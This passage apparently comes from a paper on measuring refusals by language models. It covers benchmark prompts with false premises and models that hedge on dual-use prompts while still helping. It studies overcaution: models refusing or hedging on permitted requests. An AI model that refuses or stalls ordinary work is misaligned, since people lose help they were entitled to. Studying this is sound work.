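Matched prompts can also contain errors. One question in the political test set from López-Ávila and colleagues asks about constitutional problems after Pakistan's "2019 military coup", which never happened. A good model should dispute the premise, and an automatic judge could mistake that for a refusal. Partial answers can also be misclassified. In RefusalBench, half of 18 frontier models often hedged on dual-use prompts but still helped. When only refusals are measured, such a response is counted as full compliance, even if the model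 left out the dangerous part.
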